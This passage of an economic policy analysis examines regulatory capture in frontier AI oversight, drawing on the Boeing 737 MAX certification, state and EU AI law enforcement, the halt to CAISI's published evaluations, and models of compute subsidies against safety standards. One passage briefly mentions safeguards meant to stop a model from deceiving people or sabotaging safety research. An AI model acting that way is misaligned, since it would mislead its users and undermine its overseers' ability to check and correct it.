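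If lobbying cut an AI developer's chance of punishment by as much as Lambert found for banks, the chance in the running example would fall from 0.8 to 0.44. The expected penalty would be about 22, and the standard of 10 would no longer hold. Lambert's figure may not apply to AI, since thousands of banks share a few supervisors while there are only about five frontier developers. A regulator can hardly overlook one of so few companies, but each has far more influence in Washington than an ordinary bank.

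### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had detailed rules and full power to refuse a certificate when Boeing developed the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing the 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The main account of how the 737 MAX passed its checks is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It draws on about 600,000 pages of records and some two dozen interviews, and attributes the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture".

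American law lets the FAA delegate checks. Under a program it set up in 2005, a manufacturer's own employees, called authorized representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The FAA meant to hand over familiar, low-risk items and keep new or critical ones for itself. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, about 24 of them engineers, for about 1,500 representatives.

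The representatives knew things that the FAA needed to know:

- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test.
- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
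- In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS switching on repeatedly, which is what happened in both crashes.

The committee found no evidence that any of them passed this on to the FAA. Not all of these failures to report broke a rule, because the FAA did not require representatives to report such things. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

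The FAA's oversight was also weak on matters it had not delegated. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. On two other safety questions, a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787, FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing.

Settling with Boeing did little to help. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations into the company, over matters such as badly shaped fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. It settled all of them for $12 million, plus another $24 million over five years if Boeing broke its promises. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit in the period when most of the violations occurred. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had not kept some of its promises and that the FAA had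 not claimed the extra money.

Lack of capacity explains part of this. No office with 24 engineers could follow the work of 1,500 people, and the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that the FAA had no proper way of deciding how many staff it needed. But industry influence helped create the shortage. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to improve certification together with industry. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee chaired the resulting panel, and the FAA expanded delegation on the panel's advice. Unions representing FAA staff objected in February 2017, a month before the plane's approval. They wrote that expecting a company to always rule against its own financial interest "contradicts human nature".

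Delegation can work. The FAA has used it for more than 50 years, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. It went wrong when the FAA delegated more than it could check. AI oversight already relies on company staff, since the internal teams that the White House accord calls for will work for the developer and report to its board. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks but doesn't require them to report. A legal duty to tell the regulator would close this gap, which also allowed Boeing's representatives to stay silent, provided that the regulator had staff to review the reports.

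### Enforcement of AI laws so far

Weak enforcement of an AI rule could come from industry influence, political choice or lack of capacity. An agency that is slow with every company, including those without lobbyists, is probably short of staff. If senior officials announce that they prefer not to punish anyone, the cause is political choice. Influence is the most likely cause when a decision favors a company that asked for it and overrides the agency's experts, as happened at the FAA. These causes overlap, because companies also lobby for budget cuts and support the politicians who make the choices.

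| | Who can punish | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue for a developer with $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.02 percent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.02, then 0.06 percent |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3 percent |
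| White House accord | Nobody | None | 0 |

A developer breaks California's SB 53 if it fails to publish the required documents, makes materially false statements about its compliance or does not report an incident. Private parties cannot sue over these violations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. Enforcing these requirements therefore depends on the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who in late 2025 was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). In early 2026 the state had not yet released its official incident-reporting system. The risk summaries developers must file every three months are confidential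 (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*), so outsiders cannot compare them with what the companies publish.

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first known accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The model had reached that level, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model.

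The dispute exposes a weakness in laws that punish developers for breaking their own plans. The developer writes the plan and can later explain what it meant. A court might reject an interpretation that the company published on the day of the release, but the attorney general would have to use scarce staff time on a case that might bring in $1 million. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 counts as a large developer, takes in that much in less than a day. Developers also learn that specific promises are risky, so they may promise less in later plans.

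A complaint cannot lead to a fine unless the attorney general takes it up. Lack of capacity is enough to explain a slow start, even without pressure from OpenAI. The small fines and the missing audits have more to do with how the legislature drafted the law. Senator Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53 and predicted that audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*). On 18 November California released recommendations for new legislation, with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

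New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there are no violations yet. The state has prepared for enforcement more visibly than California did. Its new oversight office, DIGIT, can write rules. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

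New York has also opened a research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). This could raise the chance of finding a violation, but the act does not let the state demand a model for testing, so the center may be limited to what developers release or agree to show. Its independence will also depend on who the donors are. The fines, which were set during negotiations with Governor Hochul, are the weakest part of the law.

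In the European Union, the maximum fine for a developer with $5 billion in revenue is $150 million. Even with a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $15 million, compared with $100,000 for a single violation in California.

The AI Office gained its full powers in August 2026, too recently to judge how it uses them. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a €120 million fine. A fine under the AI Act before the end of 2026 would be unusually quick, so time and staffing are enough to explain why there has been none. Political choice may matter more later. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the fine on X an attack on all American technology platforms, and the leading frontier AI developers are also American. If the Commission opens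 cases and then lets them lapse during trade disputes, lack of staff will no longer be a good explanation.

The White House accord has no penalties because the administration did not want any, as Trump's remarks about self-policing show. Thirteen days before the signing, 20 organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory government safety standards and compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. The accord's signatories benefit from the lack of penalties, and their influence may have contributed to it, but the administration's stated preference is the simpler explanation.

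California law could make the accord partly enforceable. If a developer copied the accord's controls into the safety plan it publishes there, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for falsely claiming to follow them. A developer's refusal to include the controls would show how binding it considers the accord.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the order, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers would keep submitting models, but most results would stay secret.

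The halt followed Trump's executive order of 2 June, which called for a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and the aim of protecting critical infrastructure, but he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" because open findings help other researchers. He also pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and reported security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November, so the letter seems to have changed little.

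The security argument has some merit. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers, and officials might reasonably want to check evaluations before release. These concerns would justify holding back technical details or delaying a report until the developer had fixed the problem, but they are a poor reason to withhold a summary of whether a model's safeguards worked.

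Political choice explains the halt better than industry influence does. A developer with a bad result gains from secrecy, and any developer may have welcomed the halt. But American developers also lost by it, because CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped them sell their own models as safer. Lack of capacity does not explain the halt either, because CAISI had already done the work. Evidence that developers had asked for the order would change this assessment.

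Whatever the motive, secrecy weakens enforcement by others. California's attorney general cannot test a model, and CAISI's reports were among the few independent sources that might have shown a developer's safety statement to be false. They could also have helped people injured by a model to sue, or an insurer to raise a developer's premium. In the running example, a change like this could lower the chance of punishment from 0.8 toward 0.4 without any legislator changing the standard or the fine.

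### Federal rules that could start out weak

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026. Khan, of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examined what each provision would need to work. In the blueprint, OpenAI asks for more than the White House does, including a mandatory CAISI evaluation before a developer releases a frontier model. The blueprint's liability principle does not give developers blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harms.

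But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If the center could finish only half of its evaluations in time, the other half of the models would be released unevaluated, and a developer that wanted less scrutiny could get it by lobbying against CAISI's budget.

The blueprint would also have developers write their own safety frameworks and decide what to remove from their public reports to protect security and trade secrets. Outside auditors would check whether a developer had followed its framework, but not whether the removals were justified. Khan suggests that developers file complete, confidential versions of these reports with a regulator, and that someone have the power to settle disputes over what to leave out. Several of the duties depend on the term "severe risk",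 which the blueprint does not define.

Khan considers the order of events the most urgent danger. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks, and could do so immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests. In the meantime, SB 53 would be gone with nothing in its place. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI shows that its tests work.

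OpenAI may have proposed this because it is the most that Congress would pass or because it suits the company, and the text doesn't show which. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could stop or reverse a release that failed its tests. This would fix the largest gap in OpenAI's version. But the FAA had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX and certified it anyway, so Anthropic's system would also need limits on how much checking the government could hand back to developers, and enough government engineers to do the rest.

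## How influence shapes subsidies to developers

Governments have found billions to help companies build AI but have struggled to fund engineers who can check it. Companies lobby for that money as well as for lighter rules, and in Washington they often deal with the same department about both.

### Where the public money goes

Most capability subsidies reach developers indirectly, through cheaper chips, electricity and buildings. The largest American program comes from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to support chip factories. By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion of about $31.5 billion in grants, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It has also awarded $6.8 billion in loans. Cars, phones and weapons use these chips too, so only part of the money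 helps AI developers.

Tax relief is harder to count. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. It also let companies in any industry deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which helps those that buy servers for data centers. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, reported in April 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centers.

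Support for energy and land has grown as well. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The department has also picked four of its own sites where companies can build AI data centers.

The British government plans to cut the price of electricity for data centers in some "AI Growth Zones" from April 2027, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. At that rate, a data center that drew 100 megawatts all year would save about £21 million, nearly a third of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget. The government argues that these sites use power the grid cannot carry elsewhere, so part of the discount may be a fair price.

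| | Capability support | Safety support |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip grants, loans and tax credits; a $1 billion reactor loan; state tax exemptions | About $10 million a year for CAISI |
| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI companies; cheaper electricity | £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute; an initial £15 million for alignment research grants, announced in 2025 |
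| European Union | A €20 billion fund, announced in February 2025, for four "gigafactories", very large computing centers for AI | About €9 million for contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models |

The two columns do not give a ratio for any of the three, because some amounts are yearly and others cover many years, a loan costs the government less than a grant of the same size, and the gigafactory plan relies heavily on private investors. Britain and the EU also give researchers and start-ups free time on public supercomputers to test or train models.

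A fairer comparison is within NIST, which houses both CAISI and the office that funds chip research. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists $874 million in research money offered in July 2026. Up to $34 million would pay for security work, specifically ways to detect counterfeit or malicious components. The other $840 million, about 25 times as much, is for hardware that makes AI and other advanced computing faster or more efficient. It is also about 84 times CAISI's yearly budget. The awards are not final, they may last several years, and the government will receive shares in return, so the subsidy is smaller than the announced amount.

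### Why subsidies are easy to lobby for

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Divided among roughly 130 million American households, $874 million is less than $7 each, while the seven companies would get an average of about $125 million each. The companies therefore have far more reason to hire lobbyists than any household does.

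Stigler argued that industries usually don't seek cash subsidies because newcomers would claim a share. That argument is weaker when the government picks recipients by name or when few newcomers can afford to enter, and both conditions hold for much government support for AI. Subsidies also divide the industry less than safety rules do. Anthropic and OpenAI have backed opposing bills on regulation, but both gain from cheaper chips and power.

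In the running example, influence weakens a safety standard gradually but can switch on a subsidy all at once. Suppose the government gives the developer 10 with no conditions. Raising the money costs taxpayers 13, because the cost of public funds is 0.3, so society loses 3. A regulator with capture weight λ adds 10λ for the developer's gain, so it approves the payment if λ is above 0.3. This threshold is the same for a payment of any size. A regulator just above it would approve 100 as readily as 10, and only the budget or public opposition would stop the payment. By comparison, a capture weight of 0.3 lowers the safety standard from 10 to about 8.2.

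Public opposition sometimes stops a subsidy. In early November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and the company withdrew the suggestion. In October OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend the 35 percent chip tax credit to AI servers, data centers and grid equipment. That request drew much less attention, although it could also have been worth billions.

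### Political ties and public money

The best evidence on whether connections help a company get public money comes from the 2008 bank rescue, when the US Treasury bought about $205 billion of shares in banks under its Capital Purchase Program. For *The Politics of Government Investment* (2012), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura collected the applications of publicly traded financial firms by hand, so they could compare firms that got money with firms that applied and did not. Most studies of subsidies cover only the recipients.

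The measures of political ties included lobbying, campaign contributions, directors who had worked for the government, and whether the firm's home district had a representative on the House committee that oversees finance. Firms with ties were more likely to get the money than similar firms without them.

The Treasury's investments in connected banks did worse than its other investments, which suggests that officials were not simply using better knowledge of those banks to pick the sound ones. An earlier version of the study found that ties helped most when a bank was weak, even though the Treasury had described the program as one for healthy institutions. Connected banks may have differed in some way the data did not capture, but favoritism is the more likely explanation.

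Benjamin Blau, Tyler Brough and Diana Thomas estimated in 2013 that banks got between $486 and $586 of rescue money for every dollar they had spent on lobbying in the previous five years. That figure is a poor measure of the return on lobbying, because the program based the size of each investment on the size of the bank, and large banks lobby more.

There is less evidence on technology subsidies. Hong Cheng, Hanbing Fan, Takeo Hoshi and Dezhuang Hu found in 2019 that innovation subsidies in China went disproportionately to state-owned and politically connected companies, and that political connections mattered more than state ownership. The subsidized companies filed more patents but were not clearly more productive or profitable. China's political system differs from America's, so the result is only a reason to check whether the same thing happens in the United States.

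Nobody seems to have repeated Duchin and Sosyura's comparison of politically connected applicants with others for American chip or AI subsidies. GAO found that Commerce chose nine recent chip projects by its published criteria and gave most weight to economic and national security. This is somewhat reassuring, but officials have wide discretion in judging "potential impact" on national security, and GAO did not compare connected applicants with others. A proper test would require the names and political ties of the companies Commerce turned down.

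The room for favoritism has grown since 2025. The Commerce Department has canceled $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress provided for chip research, amended the awards of 14 companies, and begun to consider whether applicants will give the government shares. Companies that depend on such decisions have more reason to stay on good terms with the administration, even if it shows no favoritism.

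### When the regulator is also an investor

By October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals that gave the government shares or the right to acquire them, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest was a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which the government bought in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. It paid less than the market price, and $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received. The deal was a less generous subsidy than the grants, because Intel had to give up shares for the money.

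The government's stake in Intel had risen to roughly $41 billion by October. That is good for taxpayers, but it gives the government a reason to care about the company's share price when it sets tariffs, export rules or chip policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America* notes that the departments buying stakes have promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments.

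The Commerce Department has the largest role in these deals. Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*, written by an opponent of the deals, links the department to 27 of 41 companies and notes that the CHIPS Act does not expressly authorize taking stock. Commerce also houses CAISI, and all three leading AI bills in Congress would put their new regulator in the department.

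The government's portfolio does not yet include a frontier developer. In July 2026 Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent, then worth about $42.6 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The report came days after Washington delayed the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit an OpenAI model, and that such a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

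This was one company's idea more than a joint request by the industry. Altman had promoted it to the administration for a year, but Trump's public remarks about it in June surprised some leading AI companies (Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). Anthropic had held no talks about it as of July. Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

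In the running example, a 5 percent government stake does little damage by itself. If officials count the government's share of the profit as a bonus on top of social welfare, the capture weight is 0.05 and the standard falls from 10 to about 9.6. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on the top AI companies. Under the same assumption, that tax would raise the capture weight to 0.5 and lower the standard to about 7.3. Sanders wants the public to share the gains from AI, but a larger public stake also makes strict rules more expensive for the government.

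The political incentive may be stronger than the financial one. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that Trump has said he "should be a stockbroker". A president who treats a rising share price as a personal success will not want a government test to lower it. Dividends could also change what voters want, since a household that gets a yearly check from AI companies could lose money under a strict standard.

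Government shareholdings could also help a regulator. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, who called the stakes in AI's supply chain an "important point of leverage" for a president who wanted to regulate the industry. But the government's influence as an owner depends on the terms of each deal, and the Intel stake came without a board seat. Outsiders cannot easily check those terms. A Treasury spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that agencies report their stakes "in different ways", and the fullest public list comes from a think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations.

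Governments have similar conflicts of interest because they are both customers and promoters of their own industries. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department's later dispute with Anthropic over terms of use ended with the government declaring the company a supply chain risk. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. The government restricts those sales for security reasons, but under the deal it earned money from each sale it allowed.

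The French state investment bank Bpifrance already owned a stake in the developer Mistral in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The stake was small, and France had long wanted a European rival to the American companies, so it would probably have taken that position without it. The final AI Act kept binding rules for these models. The European Commission now enforces those rules and also leads the gigafactory program. In Britain, one department runs both the AI Security Institute and the growth zones.

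Congress has separated the promotion and regulation of an industry before. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress gave regulation to a new agency. In 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation, but the FAA still certified the 737 MAX two decades later. Separating the two jobs removes an official reason to go easy on a company, but it doesn't change lobbying, delegation or small budgets.

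### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

A capability subsidy does not always make AI more dangerous, because developers can also use cheap computing power, or compute, for safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled this choice. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

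safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

The safety figure is the odds that the firm avoids a disaster, so 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the firm is, and α and β measure how quickly more compute improves each result. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If customers buy only products that are both safe and capable, as with self-driving cars, θ may be low or even negative.

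A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of all the firms' performance. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, every firm pays a cost *d*. Each firm therefore maximizes

(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × *d*) − cost of compute.

If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, the extra safety work multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^α, but performance also rises by a factor of 2^β, which makes safety harder. Together, these effects multiply the odds by 2^(α − θβ). In the table, α and β are both 0.5 and the firm starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

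| θ | Odds multiplied by | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 91.5 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 90 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 88.3 percent |

The table keeps the split between safety and performance fixed. Jensen and colleagues let identical firms choose the split and found the same threshold. Cheaper compute raises safety when θ is below α/β and lowers it when θ is above. Above the threshold, every firm uses the cheaper compute to increase its capability faster than its safety.

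Chip grants, tax relief and cheap electricity lower costs for many firms at once, so this is the result that applies to these subsidies. Nobody knows the value of θ. The paper cites research showing that chatbots' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models grew, but this is weak evidence about catastrophic risks. A model that cannot help design a pathogen needs no safeguard against doing so, which suggests that θ is higher for the most dangerous abilities.

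When a subsidy goes to a single firm, a modest amount can lower safety, but a very large amount makes disaster almost impossible in the model, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored firm can afford to spend heavily on safety. The result for large subsidies holds only if firms fear a disaster at least a little and better performance has no value beyond winning. In practice, a government would have to create a near-monopoly and trust it to be careful. A leading developer could use the result to argue for the help it wants, and the model does not cover how a dominant developer would then influence its regulator.

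Subsidizing the more safety-minded firm seems like an obvious compromise, but it can backfire. Suppose either firm can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and one firm fears a disaster more than the other. If the government gives the careful firm cheaper compute, its rival falls behind and cuts safety to catch up. The careful firm may not be able to make up for that. If the government helps the reckless firm instead, that firm feels less pressure and spends more on safety, while the careful firm cuts its own safety only slightly. These invented figures show how the total can change:

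| Subsidy goes to | Careful firm avoids disaster | Reckless firm avoids disaster | Neither causes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 percent | 80 percent | 76 percent |
| Careful firm | 97 percent | 75 percent | 73 percent |
| Reckless firm | 94 percent | 84 percent | 79 percent |

The backfire is common in the model but does not always happen. When θ is high, helping the careful firm can be better, for instance if safety work is very productive. It is also better to help the firm with the more realistic belief about safety when the other firm wrongly believes that safety is very easy to achieve, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the two beliefs are far enough apart.

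quevivasbien, in *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post that uses the same payoff equation, found that charging the careful firm more was usually safer, even when that firm was also better at safety work. The post suggests a reason to doubt this, which is that firms in the model never give up. If a rival that fell far enough behind left the race, helping the careful firm would look much better.

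Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. Their model also has no regulator, no repeated rounds and no way for firms to promise safety in return for cheap compute. It is useful mainly as a warning that funding a responsible company may not make the industry safer. In addition, every firm will describe itself as the careful one, and a government under industry influence will tend to help the firm that lobbies best.

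### Who profits from a compute subsidy

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, asked who benefits when a government subsidizes compute. In their model, one provider sells access to its AI model to two competing companies that build products on it, as the legal software companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters do with OpenAI's models. Each company pays the provider for fine-tuning, which is further training on the company's own data, and for every query its customers make.

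The government pays a share of the provider's compute costs for fine-tuning. Some Chinese cities already run such programs, and Shenzhen's covers up to half of a company's compute costs, with a budget of 500 million yuan a year. The provider then lowers its fine-tuning price, so the two companies train on more data and their products improve. More customers use the products, so the provider raises its price per query.

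The provider's profit always rises. The two companies gain from cheaper fine-tuning and higher sales, but they also spend more on preparing data and pay more for each query. When compute is expensive, they fine-tune so little that the lower price saves them hardly anything, and their profits fall. A subsidy meant to help start-ups that build on AI models could therefore leave them worse off while raising the profits of the developer that supplies them.

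Consumers always gain too, but Qian and colleagues found that their gain exceeds the cost of the subsidy only if compute and data preparation are fairly cheap and the government does not pay too large a share. Companies are likely to push hardest for subsidies when compute is expensive, which is when subsidies are the worst value for consumers. If each unit of public money costs society 1.3 units, as in the running example, even fewer subsidies are worth their cost.

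This test leaves out companies' profits, so a subsidy that fails it could still benefit the economy as a whole. The model also ignores safety and has only one provider, whereas real providers race each other, as the firms in Jensen and colleagues' model do. If capability grows faster than safety, the same subsidy could give consumers better products and developers higher profits while making a disaster more likely. People who noticed the better products and higher profits would have little reason to object.

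## Whether subsidies can replace safety standards

Cheap chips and electricity help developers whether or not their models become safer. A safety subsidy pays for safety work, so a government could get the effort it wants without forcing anyone. If subsidies worked as well as standards, a government facing a hostile industry would do better to use subsidies.

Two policies are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, as a warm coat makes a heater less useful, and complements if having one makes the other more useful. The case for replacing safety standards with subsidies depends on the two being close to perfect substitutes, meaning that either could do the whole job alone.

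### The case for paying

The economist Arthur Pigou suggested that governments could either tax pollution or subsidize efforts to reduce it (Fullerton 2001). The same reasoning applies to safety. In the running example, each unit of safety effort is worth 2 to the developer and 8 to other people. If the government pays the developer 8 per unit, the developer gains 10 from each unit, which equals the unit's value to society. The developer then chooses 10 units without any rule.

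| | No policy | Standard of 10 | Subsidy of 8 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effort | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Public payment | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Developer's balance | 2 | −30 | 50 |
| Change for the developer | | −32 | +48 |
| Social welfare | 18 | 50 | 50 |

The standard and the subsidy differ only in who pays. The developer loses 32 under the standard and gains 48 under the subsidy, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the standard and for the subsidy. The subsidy therefore looks like the same policy without the developer's opposition.

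The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. There is only one company.
2. The government can measure safety effort.
3. Public money costs society nothing beyond the amount paid.
4. The regulator is impartial, so its capture weight is zero.

None of the four conditions holds for frontier AI. The cost of public money is the easiest to add to the example, and it alone makes the subsidy much less attractive.

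### What the money costs

To get *s* units of effort, the government has to pay *s* − 2 for each unit, because the developer's own benefit covers the other 2. It pays that rate on all *s* units. With a cost of public funds of 0.3, social welfare is

10*s* − *s*²/2 − 0.3 × *s*(*s* − 2).

Welfare is highest, at 35, when *s* is about 6.6 and the government pays 4.6 per unit. Paying the full 8 per unit would produce 10 units of effort, but raising the 80 would cost an extra 24 and leave welfare at 26. An impartial regulator therefore chooses a level of safety well below the ideal.

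A levy on developers could raise the money without that loss. But if the developer paid a fixed levy of 80 to finance its own subsidy, its balance would fall from 50 to −30, the same as under the standard, so it would have the same reason to fight the policy.

A standard needs enforcement instead of money, because the developer obeys a standard of *s* only if the expected penalty is at least (*s* − 2)²/2. A standard of about 4.5 gives the same welfare as the impartial subsidy, and enforcing it takes an expected penalty of about 3.2, a tenth of the 32 that the ideal standard requires. The subsidy is better only if the expected penalty is below 3.2. It would therefore be better than the White House accord, which has no penalties, but worse than a standard with even moderate enforcement.

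The per-unit subsidy is wasteful, however, because it pays for the 2 units the developer would have supplied anyway and pays the full rate for early units that cost the developer little. The government could instead offer one grant to any developer that reaches a set level. Reaching 10 units would leave the developer 32 worse off than supplying 2, so a grant of 32 would achieve what the per-unit subsidy achieves for 80.

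With the cost of public funds included, the best grant of this kind requires about 8.2 units and gives a welfare of 42.6. A standard needs an expected penalty of about 8.6 to match that welfare. This comparison slightly favors the grant because it assumes that the government never pays a developer that has missed the required level.

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of work that follows the compute-price model of Jensen and colleagues, reaches a similar result for developers in a race. It compares three policies:

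- a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research;
- a subsidy for developers whose plans an auditor certifies as meeting a safety threshold;
- a penalty for developers that miss the threshold.

The certification subsidy, the penalty and the subsidy for safety research all generally did better than cheap compute that developers could use as they liked. The first two could be significantly more effective than the research subsidy, both in cost and in the safety gained.

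The auditor in this scheme judges how safe a developer will be after it receives the subsidy. This avoids a problem in the earlier model, in which helping a careful developer could make its reckless rival cut corners. Here the reckless developer can qualify too, and a careful one would lose the subsidy if it relaxed its standards. But the subsidy covers all of a certified developer's spending, including on capability, so an auditor who certified too easily would subsidize capability work.

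### Measuring effort and cost

The example counts safety effort in units, but nobody can do that for a real developer. Some work, such as protecting a model from theft, is plainly about safety, but much of the rest also improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and easier to sell. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

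Gan's model divides a developer's computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator loses little by committing to a fixed rule before it knows how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability. In that case, what the regulator learns about the overlap changes which allocations it can afford. A real regulator would have to estimate the overlap from what developers tell it about their own research.

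Mislabeling reduces welfare under both policies. Suppose the developer can pass off 5 units of ordinary product work as safety effort. Under a subsidy of 8 per unit, it still puts in 10 real units of effort but collects another 40 for the mislabeled work, and raising that money costs society 12. Under a standard of 10, the developer puts in only 5 real units and reports 10, so welfare falls by 12.5, from 50 to 37.5.

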